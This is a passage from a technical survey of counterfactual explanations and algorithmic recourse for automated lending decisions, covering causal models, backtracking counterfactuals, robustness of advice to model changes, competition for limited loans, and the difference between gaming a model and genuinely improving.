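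Common patterns in the data may also be unfair. If local employers have rarely promoted women, few women on file will have high salaries, and a method that learns from the file will treat a well-paid woman as implausible. A small group can be disadvantaged by its size alone, because profiles that are ordinary within it may be too rare in the whole dataset to pass a density threshold.

Defenders of plausibility can answer that it is meant to be used alongside rules about what people can change. FACE removes links that break the rules, and TRD excludes forbidden values before it draws any profiles, so all of TRD's suggestions in the tests were actionable. Rules about single inputs would allow the insurer's advice to do more sport, and plausibility would allow advice to be younger, but a method that uses both checks has a good chance of rejecting both suggestions. However, the rules cover only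 what someone thought to write down, and data that record each person once can't show how people's finances change. Poyiadzi and colleagues left open how well FACE's suggestions match the changes people really make.

This answer doesn't address the complaint about fairness. A plausible suggestion shows what successful applicants have been like, but it doesn't justify the lender's preference for them. Someone contesting a decision may be better off with an implausible counterfactual. For example, the law-school explanations that changed a student's race were useful evidence even if no white student had the same grades and exam score. The closest counterfactual may also be better for understanding a model, since people in a later experiment learned more from the closest examples than from plausible ones.

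## From 2020: what happens to the other inputs when one changes

Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and a refused applicant could get the loan with either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job. Barocas and colleagues, who give this example, point out that her practical options tend to change both inputs. A better-paid job raises her income but resets her length of employment to zero. Waiting for a raise in her current job improves both, so a raise of less than $5,000 is enough.

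If the model is linear, half of each change together is also enough. Say she has been in her job for a year. If she takes a new job that pays $10,000 more, she gains twice the extra income she needed but loses twelve months of service, twice the extra service she needed, so she is exactly as far from the decision boundary as before. If she instead stays for three more months and gets a $2,500 raise, she qualifies. Anyone relying on "had you earned $5,000 more, you would have got the loan" would have wrongly predicted approval in the first case and refusal in the second. And if a $5,000 raise would take six months of gruelling work, she may as well skip the extra work, because by then she will have served long enough to qualify anyway.

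To foresee such results, we need to know what produces each input and what else it affects.

### How salary produces savings

A structural causal model sets this out in equations. In the definition that *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it has observed variables, background variables that depend on things outside the model, an equation for each observed variable, and probabilities for the background variables. Karimi and colleagues wrote a small one for the two-input lender's applicants, who typically save 30% of their salary:

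salary := U₁

savings := 0.3 × salary + U₂

The sign ":=" means "is produced by", and it works in one direction only. Ordinary algebra would let us rearrange the second equation to calculate salary from savings, but putting money in an account doesn't raise anyone's pay. U₁ stands for whatever determines a person's salary, and U₂ for everything apart from salary that affects savings, such as thrift or an expensive car.

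To work out what would have happened to our applicant on a salary of $85,000, we take three steps:

1. Infer her background factors. She earns $75,000, and 30% of that is $22,500. She has saved $25,000, so her U₂ is $2,500.
2. Impose the change. We replace the equation for salary with "salary := 85,000" and leave the equation for savings alone.
3. Recompute the effects. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

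The lender approves her. If we had frozen her savings at $25,000, she would have scored 210,000 and been refused. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points, one directly and 1.5 through savings, so she needs $10,000 more salary instead of $25,000.

This is the interventional reading of "all else being equal". *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase in this sense, describing counterfactuals as statements about a world in which someone performed a hypothetical intervention "all else being equal". The applicant's U₂ and the equation for savings stay the same, but her savings change.

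The equations in the structural causal model don't specify when each change happens. The model gives the applicant's savings after they have grown in response to her raise. On Lewis's standard reading, she gets the raise shortly before she applies, so her savings have had no time to grow. If she saves 30% of a $10,000 raise, the extra $3,000 takes a year to build up, and until then the lender will still refuse her. Useful advice would therefore include when to reapply as well as how much to earn.

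### When the advice is sure to work

Karimi and colleagues proved that someone who changes the inputs listed in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, end up with the profile it describes if and only if those inputs have no effects on any others. The explanation guarantees approval only when this condition holds.

For our applicant, advice to save $5,000 more passes this test, because saving more doesn't change her salary. Advice to earn $100,000 doesn't pass, because her savings would rise with her salary. Following it would still get her the loan. On $100,000 she would have savings of $32,500 and a score of 262,500, so the lender would approve her easily, but she would have aimed for $15,000 more in salary than she needed.

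In other cases the advice fails outright. Karimi and colleagues imagine an agricultural team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy and can choose where to plant. A model predicts the yield from altitude, temperature and other inputs, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher field. The explanation holds temperature fixed, but a field 100 metres higher is about 1°C cooler. If the cooling reduces the yield by as much as the altitude adds, moving the paddy will not increase the yield.

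Keeping an input fixed can itself require action, which may be expensive or impossible. Under the fixed-inputs reading, our applicant would have to earn $100,000 while keeping exactly $25,000 in savings, so she would have to spend the extra $7,500 she would normally have saved. The rice growers would need a greenhouse to keep their other inputs fixed.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that requires the smallest deliberate change, instead of the closest profile. They don't count changes that follow from the deliberate ones. A $10,000 raise takes our applicant further from her present profile than $5,000 of extra savings, since the raise changes both inputs. But when they scaled each deliberate change by the input's range in simulated data, the raise was only about half as large a change as the extra savings.

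Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. One 32-year-old man had asked to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. With other inputs fixed, the best advice was to wait until he was 38. The causal method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. For 50 refused applicants, fixed-inputs advice required on average 39% more effort than causal advice under one lending model and 65% more under another. The researchers had chosen the causal graph and fitted the equations themselves, so the reduction in effort is real only if both are right.

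### Adding to a cause or overriding it

Our applicant could also get a $6,000 raise and a $2,000 gift from her family. The three steps above would replace the equation for savings with "savings := 27,000", as though she stopped saving from her salary once the gift arrived. Her score would be 81,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 216,000, and she would be refused. But she would probably keep saving, so the raise would add $1,800 to her savings, bringing them to $28,800 and her score to exactly 225,000.

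Karimi and colleagues allow both actions that override the existing causes of an input and actions that add to their effects. The right choice depends on the input. For example, a greenhouse overrides the effect of altitude on temperature, while an insulin injection adds to the insulin the body is already producing and can't stop that production.

Like Lash and colleagues, they separate inputs that people can change directly from those that change only as a result. People can't directly set their own credit score, for example, but it may rise if they save more. A method that marks the score as unchangeable would leave out this possibility, and one that marks it as changeable might recommend raising it without explaining how.

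Changing jobs is harder to represent because it alters both income and length of employment, although neither causes the other. Karimi and colleagues left such actions to later work. One remedy is to add the job change to the model as a cause of both, but then someone has to think of every such action beforehand.

### Tracing a difference back to its causes

Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "Had your savings been $28,000, you would have been approved." With her salary held at $75,000, she would have scored 215,000, so the statement is false. The interventional reading gives the same result because savings don't affect salary in this model. If a relative had given her $3,000, her salary would have stayed the same.

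But she might have had $28,000 because her salary had been higher all along. If that salary had been $85,000, she would have scored 225,000, and the sentence is true.

This is the backtracking reading, which Lewis set aside as non-standard. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave it a general mathematical form within structural causal models. The backtracking reading keeps every equation and changes the background factors, whereas the interventional reading allows a small miracle of Lewis's kind, as when we replaced the equation for salary.

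Several combinations of background factors can produce the same change. Here are three that give our applicant savings of $28,000:

| What differs | Salary | U₂ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only U₂ | $75,000 | $5,500 | 215,000 | refusal |
| both | $80,000 | $4,000 | 220,000 | refusal |
| only salary | $85,000 | $2,500 | 225,000 | approval |

To choose among them or average over them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution that they call the backtracking conditional. For a person's real background factors, it states how likely each alternative set is, and it normally favours sets close to the real ones. The calculation again has three steps:

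1. Consider the real and alternative background factors together, and keep only the pairs that fit both the facts and the supposition.
2. Add up the probabilities over the real factors, which leaves a distribution over the alternative ones.
3. Put the alternative factors through the unchanged equations.

In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated, the standard deviation is about $31,600 for salaries and $2,500 for U₂. Suppose our applicant's background factors follow bell curves centered on their real values, with these standard deviations. Given savings of $28,000, her most likely salary is then about $84,350, which gives a score of about 224,350, just short of approval. Averaged over all the salaries she might have, her chance of approval is about 47%.

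If we instead assume that her salary could hardly have been different, and give it a standard deviation of only $2,500, the chance falls almost to zero. Both calculations use the same lender's formula, equations and file, and differ only in which alternatives we treat as close. De Aguas and Jullum (2026) note in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that data about real people generally can't determine which alternatives are close, because nobody observes both a person's real background factors and the alternative ones.

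Their own proposal is to choose which background factors may differ and fix the rest at their real values. If only the factor behind salary may differ, our applicant can have savings of $28,000 only by earning $85,000, and the lender would certainly have approved her. If only U₂ may differ, the lender would certainly have refused her. Fixing the other factors also removes a strange result. If we ask about a salary of $85,000 and let every background factor vary, her U₂ varies too, although the question doesn't concern it. Since $85,000 puts her exactly on the boundary, her chance of approval drops to 50%. Fixing U₂ brings that chance back to 100%.

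Holding too much fixed can make a question unanswerable. If savings were always exactly 30% of salary, with no U₂, the equations would rule out "had your savings been $28,000 on your present salary" for anyone earning $75,000. The interventional reading never has this problem, because an intervention can always override an equation.

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation practical for complex data such as images. Its method searches for the closest background factors that make the supposition true, much as the 2017 method searches for the closest inputs. The researchers tested it on images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. When they asked for a brighter digit, the backtracking method also made the strokes thicker. The interventional method brightened the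 digit but left its strokes thin, which produced images unlike any in the data. When they asked for a thicker digit, the two methods agreed, because nothing else in the model causes thickness.

Kladny and colleagues also showed that the 2017 type of explanation is a special case of theirs, in which all the inputs form a single block with no causal relations among them. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) connects the methods through a formula with an adjustable weight. The formula gives ordinary counterfactual explanations when the weight is zero, and those of Kladny and colleagues as the weight grows without limit. Under a further mathematical condition, it gives causal recourse.

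Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, reach a similar conclusion from Lewis's closest worlds. Their definition of causation requires the person asking to choose which true statements to keep true while imagining the change, as with Girard and Triplett's list of statements to hold equal. There is no backtracking if these statements include the values of all the background factors, but there is some if they include only some of the earlier facts.

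### Which reading to use

The table applies the three readings to both of the lender's sentences. For backtracking, only the background factor behind salary may differ.

| Reading | What stays fixed | "Had your salary been $85,000, you would have been approved" | "Had your savings been $28,000, you would have been approved" | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-inputs | every input not named | false (210,000) | false (215,000) | testing the model, correcting a file |
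| Interventional | background factors and all equations except the one overridden | true (225,000) | false (215,000) | planning what to do |
| Backtracking | all equations | true (225,000) | true (225,000) | working out how a different result would have come about |

Any two readings differ on at least one of the two sentences. If an applicant hears the savings sentence from someone who is backtracking, and responds by borrowing $3,000 from her sister, she will be refused again.

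Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the interventional reading is right for recourse, because the applicant is about to change something and needs to know what will follow. They suggest backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. That seems right for diagnosis. A loan officer who wonders why an applicant fell short when similar people didn't is asking about the applicant's history, and should consider what usually produces larger savings.

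Backtracking is less convincing as a way to contest a decision, because correcting an error in our applicant's recorded savings is no reason to infer a higher salary. The other inputs should stay fixed in this case, and also when someone wants to know how the lender's formula treats savings. As von Kügelgen and colleagues observe, the 2017 method is neither interventional nor backtracking, so it would be a mistake to treat its results as a rough version of either.

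### When nobody knows the equations

Wachter and colleagues left causes out in 2017 partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. Karimi and colleagues agree that the true model is rarely known and call this the main limitation of their method. But they point out that advice given without a causal model still depends on a causal assumption, either that the inputs don't affect one another or that people can hold the other inputs fixed without effort. Both assumptions are usually false, and an applicant who receives the advice can't see that it depends on either one.

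Collecting more data solves only part of the problem. Karimi and colleagues proved in the follow-up paper on imperfect causal knowledge that if the inputs a person acts on affect other inputs, then in general no amount or type of data can guarantee recourse without the true equations. Their proof uses two models that give the same results for every observation and experiment but can give different outcomes for the same person taking the same action.

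Suppose a lender counts a savings plan in an applicant's favor, and researchers randomly assign people to take a budgeting course or skip it. A year later, half of each group has a plan. The course may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have put off everyone who would otherwise have had a plan and led everyone else to start one. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody both takes the course and skips it. A woman who skipped the course and has no plan would still have none if she had taken it in the first case, but would have one in the second.

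Karimi and colleagues respond by giving up certainty and aiming for a high probability of success. They assume that we have the correct causal graph, which shows which inputs affect which, and that no hidden factor affects several inputs at once. They offer two methods.

One method averages over many possible equations using Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole curves. It assumes that background factors are added on and follow a bell curve. An action counts as good enough if the expected score, minus a chosen number of standard deviations, reaches the threshold. Suppose we estimate that our applicant saves 30% of any extra pay, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 2 points per dollar, so we would advise a raise of $12,500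 instead of $10,000 to allow for our uncertainty about her savings rate.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people who share all the applicant's inputs that the action can't affect. In the simulated population, the average U₂ is zero, so people on $85,000 have average savings of $25,500 and score 212,500. Our applicant's extra $2,500 no longer counts, so we would have to advise a salary of $90,000. Karimi and colleagues discuss when it is reasonable to leave out such personal differences. We should keep her $2,500 if it reflects a lasting trait such as thrift, but the average is a safer guide if it reflects circumstances that may change before she reapplies.

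They compared the methods in a simulated loan market with seven inputs: age, gender, education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Because they had written the simulation's equations, they could check whether each piece of advice would have worked. These are the results for a lender using logistic regression. "Cost" is the average size of the advised change, as a percentage of the inputs' ranges.

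| How the method handles the equations | Advice that works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fits straight lines | 19% | 15.4 |
| Fits curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Averages over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Averages over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The methods that fit a single set of equations probably do so badly here because the smallest action that should reverse the refusal ends exactly on the decision boundary, where a small error can put the applicant on the wrong side. With a random forest as the lender's model, fitting straight lines worked for 94% of people. The margin of safety therefore matters a lot for some lending models and little for others. In all these tests the methods were given the correct causal graph, which a real lender would have to get from experts or guess.

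Several graphs can fit the same data. If people with higher salaries have larger savings, salary may produce savings, or savings may help people earn more, for instance by paying for training. If the second explanation is right and our applicant gets a raise to $85,000, her savings stay at $25,000 and the lender refuses her. Saving another $5,000 would get her the loan in either case.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe a mortgage applicant whose data fit two causal graphs, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both for slightly more effort. Their main method looks for the easiest action that succeeds under every graph that fits the data. Such an action may not exist, so they also tried requiring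 success under only a certain share of the graphs.

In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 people, the strict rule produced advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them (74%). The relaxed rule produced advice for 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 of them (42%). An applicant would have had no way to tell whether her advice would work. The strict rule looks better for an applicant who will spend a year following the advice, even though it leaves most people without any.

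Backtracking needs less causal knowledge in one respect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that its results depend only on how the background factors determine the observed quantities, not on the causal path between them. If one hidden factor fixes both salary and savings, it doesn't matter whether it affects savings through salary, salary through savings, or each directly. But someone still has to identify the background factors. When Kladny and colleagues reversed the causal arrow between thickness and brightness and retrained their method, it inferred different background factors and gave wrong answers about thicker digits.

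New methods in 2026 still often take the causal model as given. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which also considers whether people's actions improve their actual creditworthiness, assumes that the structural causal model is available and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

### Whether race can change while all else stays equal

Methods for giving advice can avoid this question, since nobody would advise an applicant to change race. Karimi and colleagues mark race, and anything that causes it in the model, as immutable. The question is harder to avoid when comparing fairness. The 2017 explanations for Black law students included the words "and you were 'white'". In 2020, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues proposed an individual fairness test based on how hard recourse would have been for a person if they had belonged to another group.

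Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such questions rest on a mistake about what social categories are. They compare sex and race to religious status. Belonging to a religion consists in certain beliefs, practices and doctrines, so these are not effects of belonging to it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that much of what researchers treat as effects of sex, such as people's choice of university department or career, is part of what sex is as a social category.

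If so, the usual causal diagrams are wrong in a way that better data can't fix. A diagram with an arrow from sex to department choice implies that we could cut or alter the arrow and leave everything else in place, including what it means to be a man or a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this, because if we took away enough of the differences in pay, work and expectations, we would no longer have the same category. "Had she been a man, all else being equal" would then have no definite meaning, because too much of "all else" is part of being a man or a woman.

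Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of philosophy and social science. They argue that counterfactuals about race or gender can require an incoherent theory of what these categories are, and that we often can't imagine changing them in the way the method requires. They propose principles for using counterfactuals in machine learning rather than abandoning them.

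One answer is to make claims only about the model. The law-school network received race as 0 or 1, and changing a recorded 1 to a 0 is as clearly defined as changing an exam score. The 2017 explanations are therefore meaningful on the fixed-inputs reading. But this answer covers very little. If a lender's model doesn't take race as an input, changing an applicant's recorded race doesn't change the model's decision, even if her salary is low because employers discriminated against her.

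Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest, though only as a direction for future work, that backtracking may help where intervening on race or gender makes no sense. With backtracking, we ask what else would have been different if we had observed a different race, so we don't have to imagine someone changing a person's race from outside. But the main objection still applies, because the model still has separate variables for race, salary and education, with separate equations connecting them, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that separation.

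A third answer is to specify which effects of a category we are asking about. Halpern and Pass describe a loan decision that gender affects both through salary, which the lender considers, and through how reliable the lender believes the applicant to be. If we think the lender should be allowed to consider salary but not this impression of reliability, we can examine each effect separately by holding the other factor at its actual value. De Aguas and Jullum's method allows similar choices, but they warn that which background factors must be held fixed to meet a requirement such as "keep gender fixed" depends on the causal model.

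The objection affects these two influences differently. A regulator can test the lender's impression of reliability by submitting the same file twice and changing only the recorded gender, because the lender reacts to what the file contains. There is no such test for the influence through salary. To know what the applicant would have earned as a man, we would have to imagine a different upbringing, education and working life, and decide which parts of that life were effects of being a man and which were part of what it is to be a man.

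## From 2020: when the model changes or applicants act on the advice

Suppose our applicant follows the two-input lender's advice and saves another $5,000. A year later she reapplies with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $30,000, which gives her exactly 225,000 points. But the lender has since raised its threshold to 230,000 and refuses her again. The advice assumed that the threshold would stay the same, and she had no control over that.

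The weights can change too. If the lender retrains its model on newer data and the weight on savings falls from 5 to 4.8, she scores 219,000. Even a small update can leave her refused after a year of saving, because the smallest change that reverses a decision only brings an applicant to the decision boundary or just past it.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, argued that advice is more likely to fail after the model changes if it requires only a small change from the applicant. For a linear model whose boundary shifts by δ without tilting, they put the chance of failure at 1 − e^(−ρδ), where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the suggestions clear the old boundary. If they clear it by 5,000 points on average and the threshold rises by 5,000, 63% of them fail.

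The argument assumes that larger changes go further past the boundary, which isn't always true. In the earlier example, $25,000 more salary was a larger change than $5,000 more savings, but either would put our applicant at exactly 225,000, without the margin past the boundary that she would need to be protected.

### How often advice fails after retraining

To measure the problem, Rawal and colleagues trained a model, produced advice for everyone it turned down, and trained a second model of the same kind on a shifted version of the data. They then counted how often the second model would still turn down someone who had followed the advice. The table shows these failure rates for advice from the 2017 method.

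| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 then 1980 | School results, Jordan then Kuwait | German credit, before and after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

No type of model was safe on all three datasets, and advice could fail even when the models were accurate. On the bail data, the old logistic regression was right 94% of the time and the new one 95%, yet almost all the advice failed. Taking causes into account didn't reliably help. On the German data, causal advice never failed with logistic regression but failed 96% of the time with a random forest.

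The school comparison is a harsh test because it is between two countries, a change that loan applicants rarely face between two applications to the same lender. It is also small, with fewer than 130 students in each group. The bail comparison, with over 8,000 people in each year, is closer to what happens when a lender updates its model.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Advice can fail even if the data stay the same. Several models often predict about equally well but draw their boundaries in different places, and the choice between them may be close to arbitrary. Suppose the lender could have used a second, equally accurate model that approves anyone for whom

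2 × salary + 3 × savings ≥ 247,000

Our applicant scores 225,000 on this model, so it also refuses her. With $5,000 more in savings, she would be approved under the original model but reach only 240,000 on this one. If the lender switches models while she is saving, she will be refused again even though she followed the advice.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested whether advice generated for one model also worked on others whose error rates were within about five percentage points of the original's. They compared two methods that search for the smallest change with one that uses a variational autoencoder to search for profiles resembling those of real people. On two credit datasets, the realistic profiles worked on more of the other models in almost every comparison, but required larger changes.

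One of their examples suggests why. A refused borrower had been 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. One of the smallest-change methods advised being 30 to 59 days late only twice, but 60 to 89 days late twice instead of never. The autoencoder method set all the late payments to zero, as is typical of people the model correctly approves. Another model trained on the same data is much more likely to approve the second profile. (Nobody can erase past late payments, of course, so this advice would have to concern future ones.)

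### Advice with a margin of safety

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, looked for advice that would survive an update. Their method, ROAR, replaces the penalty for missing the target under today's model with the penalty under the worst model the lender might plausibly adopt:

minimise, over x″, the largest value of penalty(changed model, x″) + λ × distance(x, x″)

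The "largest value" is taken over all changes to the model's weights within a chosen limit. ROAR starts from the applicant's real inputs and repeats two steps:

1. Find the allowed change in weights that does the most damage to the current suggestion.
2. Adjust the suggestion to do better against that change, while staying as close to the applicant as possible.

Suppose the two-input lender's weight on savings might fall from 5 to as low as 4.5, with the threshold still at 225,000. In the worst case, our applicant would need savings of $33,333. Robust advice would therefore be to save an additional $8,333 instead of $5,000. Protecting against a 10% fall in one weight would raise the extra saving required by 67%.

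The next table gives the average size of the advised change for logistic regression and, in brackets, the share of advice that still worked on a model trained on shifted data. "Actionable" is the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues.

| Data | 2017 method | Actionable | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected | 1.02 (54%) | 0.85 (53%) | 3.13 (94%) |
| Small-business loans, later years | 3.57 (31%) | 1.50 (16%) | 3.14 (98%) |
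| Students, another school | 8.37 (29%) | 5.29 (43%) | 10.88 (67%) |

On the German data, ROAR tripled the size of the recommended changes, although Upadhyay and colleagues write that it doesn't increase them substantially. On the business loans, its changes were smaller than the 2017 method's, probably because the 2017 search hadn't found the closest change. The actionable method found changes less than half as large. With neural networks, ROAR relies on a linear approximation, and on the German data only 78% of its advice worked even on the original model.

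Later papers report worse results for ROAR. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) reports that ROAR's advice required up to 10 times as much change as advice from its own method, which lets the user choose an acceptable rate of failure. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR's suggestions were up to 30 times further from the person's original data than those of the paper's method. For a neural network, the average distance could exceed that between the two most different people in the dataset, so nobody could follow the advice, even if many models would approve the result.

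That comparison, however, tested a different risk: that people slightly miss the figures they were aiming for. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists robustness to such misses as one of four kinds. The others are consistent advice for similar applicants, robustness to a switch to another good model, and robustness to a small change in the model. A method that achieves one kind reliably and with little effort may not do so for another.

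Researchers have since tried to describe the likely models more precisely, so that advice doesn't have to work for every possible one. *ElliCE* (2026) approximates the set of nearly equally accurate models with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and looks for advice that would get the applicant approved by every model inside it. For the two models above, the easiest such advice is $5,000 more salary and $4,000 more savings. With median absolute deviations of $20,000 for salary and $10,000 for savings, the distance is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for advice that works only for the original model.

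*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) instead weights the possible models by how well they fit the data. A suggestion qualifies if the average predicted probability of the wanted result is at least 1 − δ and the variance across models is at most ε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the average must be at least 90% and the standard deviation at most 10 percentage points. Guarantees like these hold only for the models considered, so they don't help an applicant whose lender rewrites its rules after a recession.

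### A fixed number of loans

Advice can fail even when the lender keeps the same formula, if the lender has a limited amount to lend. Suppose it can make 40 loans, 100 people apply, and the fortieth-best score is 225,000. Twenty refused applicants follow the advice and reach exactly 225,000. When everyone reapplies, 39 loans go to people with higher scores, and 21 people tie for the last loan.

In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) simulated this on four real and two artificial datasets. People advised to aim for the old threshold put in effort but were accepted hardly more often than if they had done nothing. Setting a higher target worked better. In one test on income data, with a large budget for changes, about 51% of those first refused succeeded. The average effort was 1.11 when each person had an individual target and 0.61 when everyone had the same one.

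The simulated lender accepted 40% of applicants however good the advice was, so each of those successes took a place from someone else. If 51% of the other 60% get in, about 31 of every 40 people the lender would have accepted must lose their places. Jabbari's measure of success leaves them out because it counts only people who were refused at first.

New applicants add to the competition. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated applicants acting on advice while new ones kept arriving, and found that the advice stayed reliable over time only under a small set of conditions.

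### Better scores and better borrowers

Our applicant could also borrow $5,000 from her sister, apply for the loan, and return the money the next day. She would score 225,000 without being any more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the actual outcome the model predicts. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts they are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which would hide a symptom but leave the infection. Vaccination would lower the risk of infection. Methods designed only to change the model's decision will recommend whichever is easier,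 even if they account for how the inputs affect one another.

ICR adds the real outcome to the structural causal model. It then searches for the easiest action that raises the probability of a good outcome to at least a chosen level, γ. Such an action always changes a cause of the outcome, since changing a symptom can't affect the outcome.

If the model that judges the new application predicts well enough, improvement also brings acceptance. With a threshold of t, the chance of acceptance is at least

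(γ − t) ÷ (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%. For a stricter lender with t = 0.8, the guarantee falls to 75%.

In a simulation of hiring programmers, the other methods only advised applicants to add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. ICR advised getting a degree or more experience, which took more effort. Following its advice also still led to acceptance after König and colleagues refitted the models on the same data, while following the other methods' advice mostly did not.

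These tests assumed correct causal knowledge, and ICR needs more of it than earlier methods did. The lender has to know what makes people repay, as well as how salary produces savings. Savings might directly help a borrower keep repaying through a period of unemployment. Or thrifty people might both save more and repay more reliably, in which case a one-off gift from a relative would raise our applicant's score without making her a better risk.

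Gaming a model isn't always wrong. König and colleagues accept that it may be justified if the model is doing something morally questionable.

### Why good advice can make decisions less accurate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, showed that offering recourse can increase a lender's errors even if people really do improve. Their main theorem assumes that:

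- the lender uses the most accurate model possible and doesn't change it
- refusing someone who would have repaid counts as the same size of error as lending to someone who defaults
- people on the decision boundary have a 50% chance of repaying
- the advice takes people to the boundary and no further.

Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. By refusing them all, the lender wrongly rejects an average of 10 who would have repaid. Now they all follow its advice and reach the boundary, where it approves them. If their chance of repaying rises to 50%, as it is for others with the same inputs, the lender makes an average of 50 errors by approving people who default. If their scores rise but their chance of repaying stays at 10%, it makes an average of 90.

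In an example with two bell-shaped groups of equal size, the overall error rate rises from roughly 10% to 31% if people improve and to 50% if they don't. Fokkema and colleagues extended the theorem to models that are close to the best, provided most of the refused applicants who act on the advice would otherwise have defaulted.

They also ran tests on real data, which didn't show whether people would repay after changing their inputs, so they had to estimate this. On census data with the 2017 method, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression and from 18% to 76% for naive Bayes, a simpler statistical model. For a model built from many decision trees, it fell from 15% to 5%. They suggest that such exceptions arise when a model is little better than guessing about the people it refuses.

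The number of errors leaves out much of what people care about. If the 100 applicants improve, 50 of them repay instead of 10. Suppose the lender makes $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, so that a 50% threshold makes sense. It earned nothing by refusing these people, and on average it earns nothing by lending to them. It loses money only if they raised their scores without improving, in which case it loses $80,000. If they do improve, the results for them are mixed, since 50 have a loan they can repay and 50 have a default on their records. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions might differ if applicants and lenders value outcomes differently.

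Much of the trouble arises because the advice takes applicants just to the decision boundary and no further. If it had taken all 100 people to a 95% chance of repaying, as ICR could aim to do, the lender would make only 5 errors and earn $90,000. Methods that only look for plausible profiles don't ensure this, because people with a common profile can still default half the time.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice could also raise its threshold in advance. Suppose anyone who falls short by up to 25,000 points will make the changes needed. If the two-input lender moves its threshold to 250,000, people who score between 225,000 and 250,000 must now make changes to get a loan they would previously have got at once. Our applicant, at 200,000, is too far below the new threshold to try. The same people end up with loans as would have without the advice. Defaults fall if the changes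 make these people more reliable borrowers; otherwise, the advice has only created extra work.

### When many people follow the same advice

A lender that retrains its model will eventually use data from people who followed its advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied whether the advice would still work after such retraining. They imagine a company whose hiring model has learned that good programmers tend to be active on GitHub. The company advises rejected applicants to be more active, and many of them use software that generates daily updates. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the next model gives it no weight and rejects them again. A master's degree, by contrast, teaches people something, so later models will probably still favor applicants who have one.

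If no hidden factor affects several of the quantities at once, advice can become invalid in this way for only two reasons. The advice may be to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity when the outcome is skill. Or the advice may be to change a cause, but the decision or the advice itself depended on an effect of the outcome.

A numerical example shows how advice to change a cause can fail. Half of all applicants have a degree. Of these, 55% are qualified, and all are active on GitHub. Of those without a degree, 45% are qualified, and these are the only ones who are active. The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only inactive people without degrees, none of whom are qualified. The advice to them is to get a degree.

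They get the degree, which makes 18% of them qualified, but on paper they now look the same as every other graduate. If they make up 20% of the data for the next model, the share of active graduates who are qualified falls from 55% to 43%, so the new model rejects all active graduates, including those who never needed advice.

In an experiment based on real college-admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactual or causal advice by nearly 80%. The rate for people who had followed ICR advice did not change, either in that experiment or in any of the artificial settings. But König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80% figure shows what can happen when gaming is easier than improving. They recommend giving people only advice that can make them better qualified.

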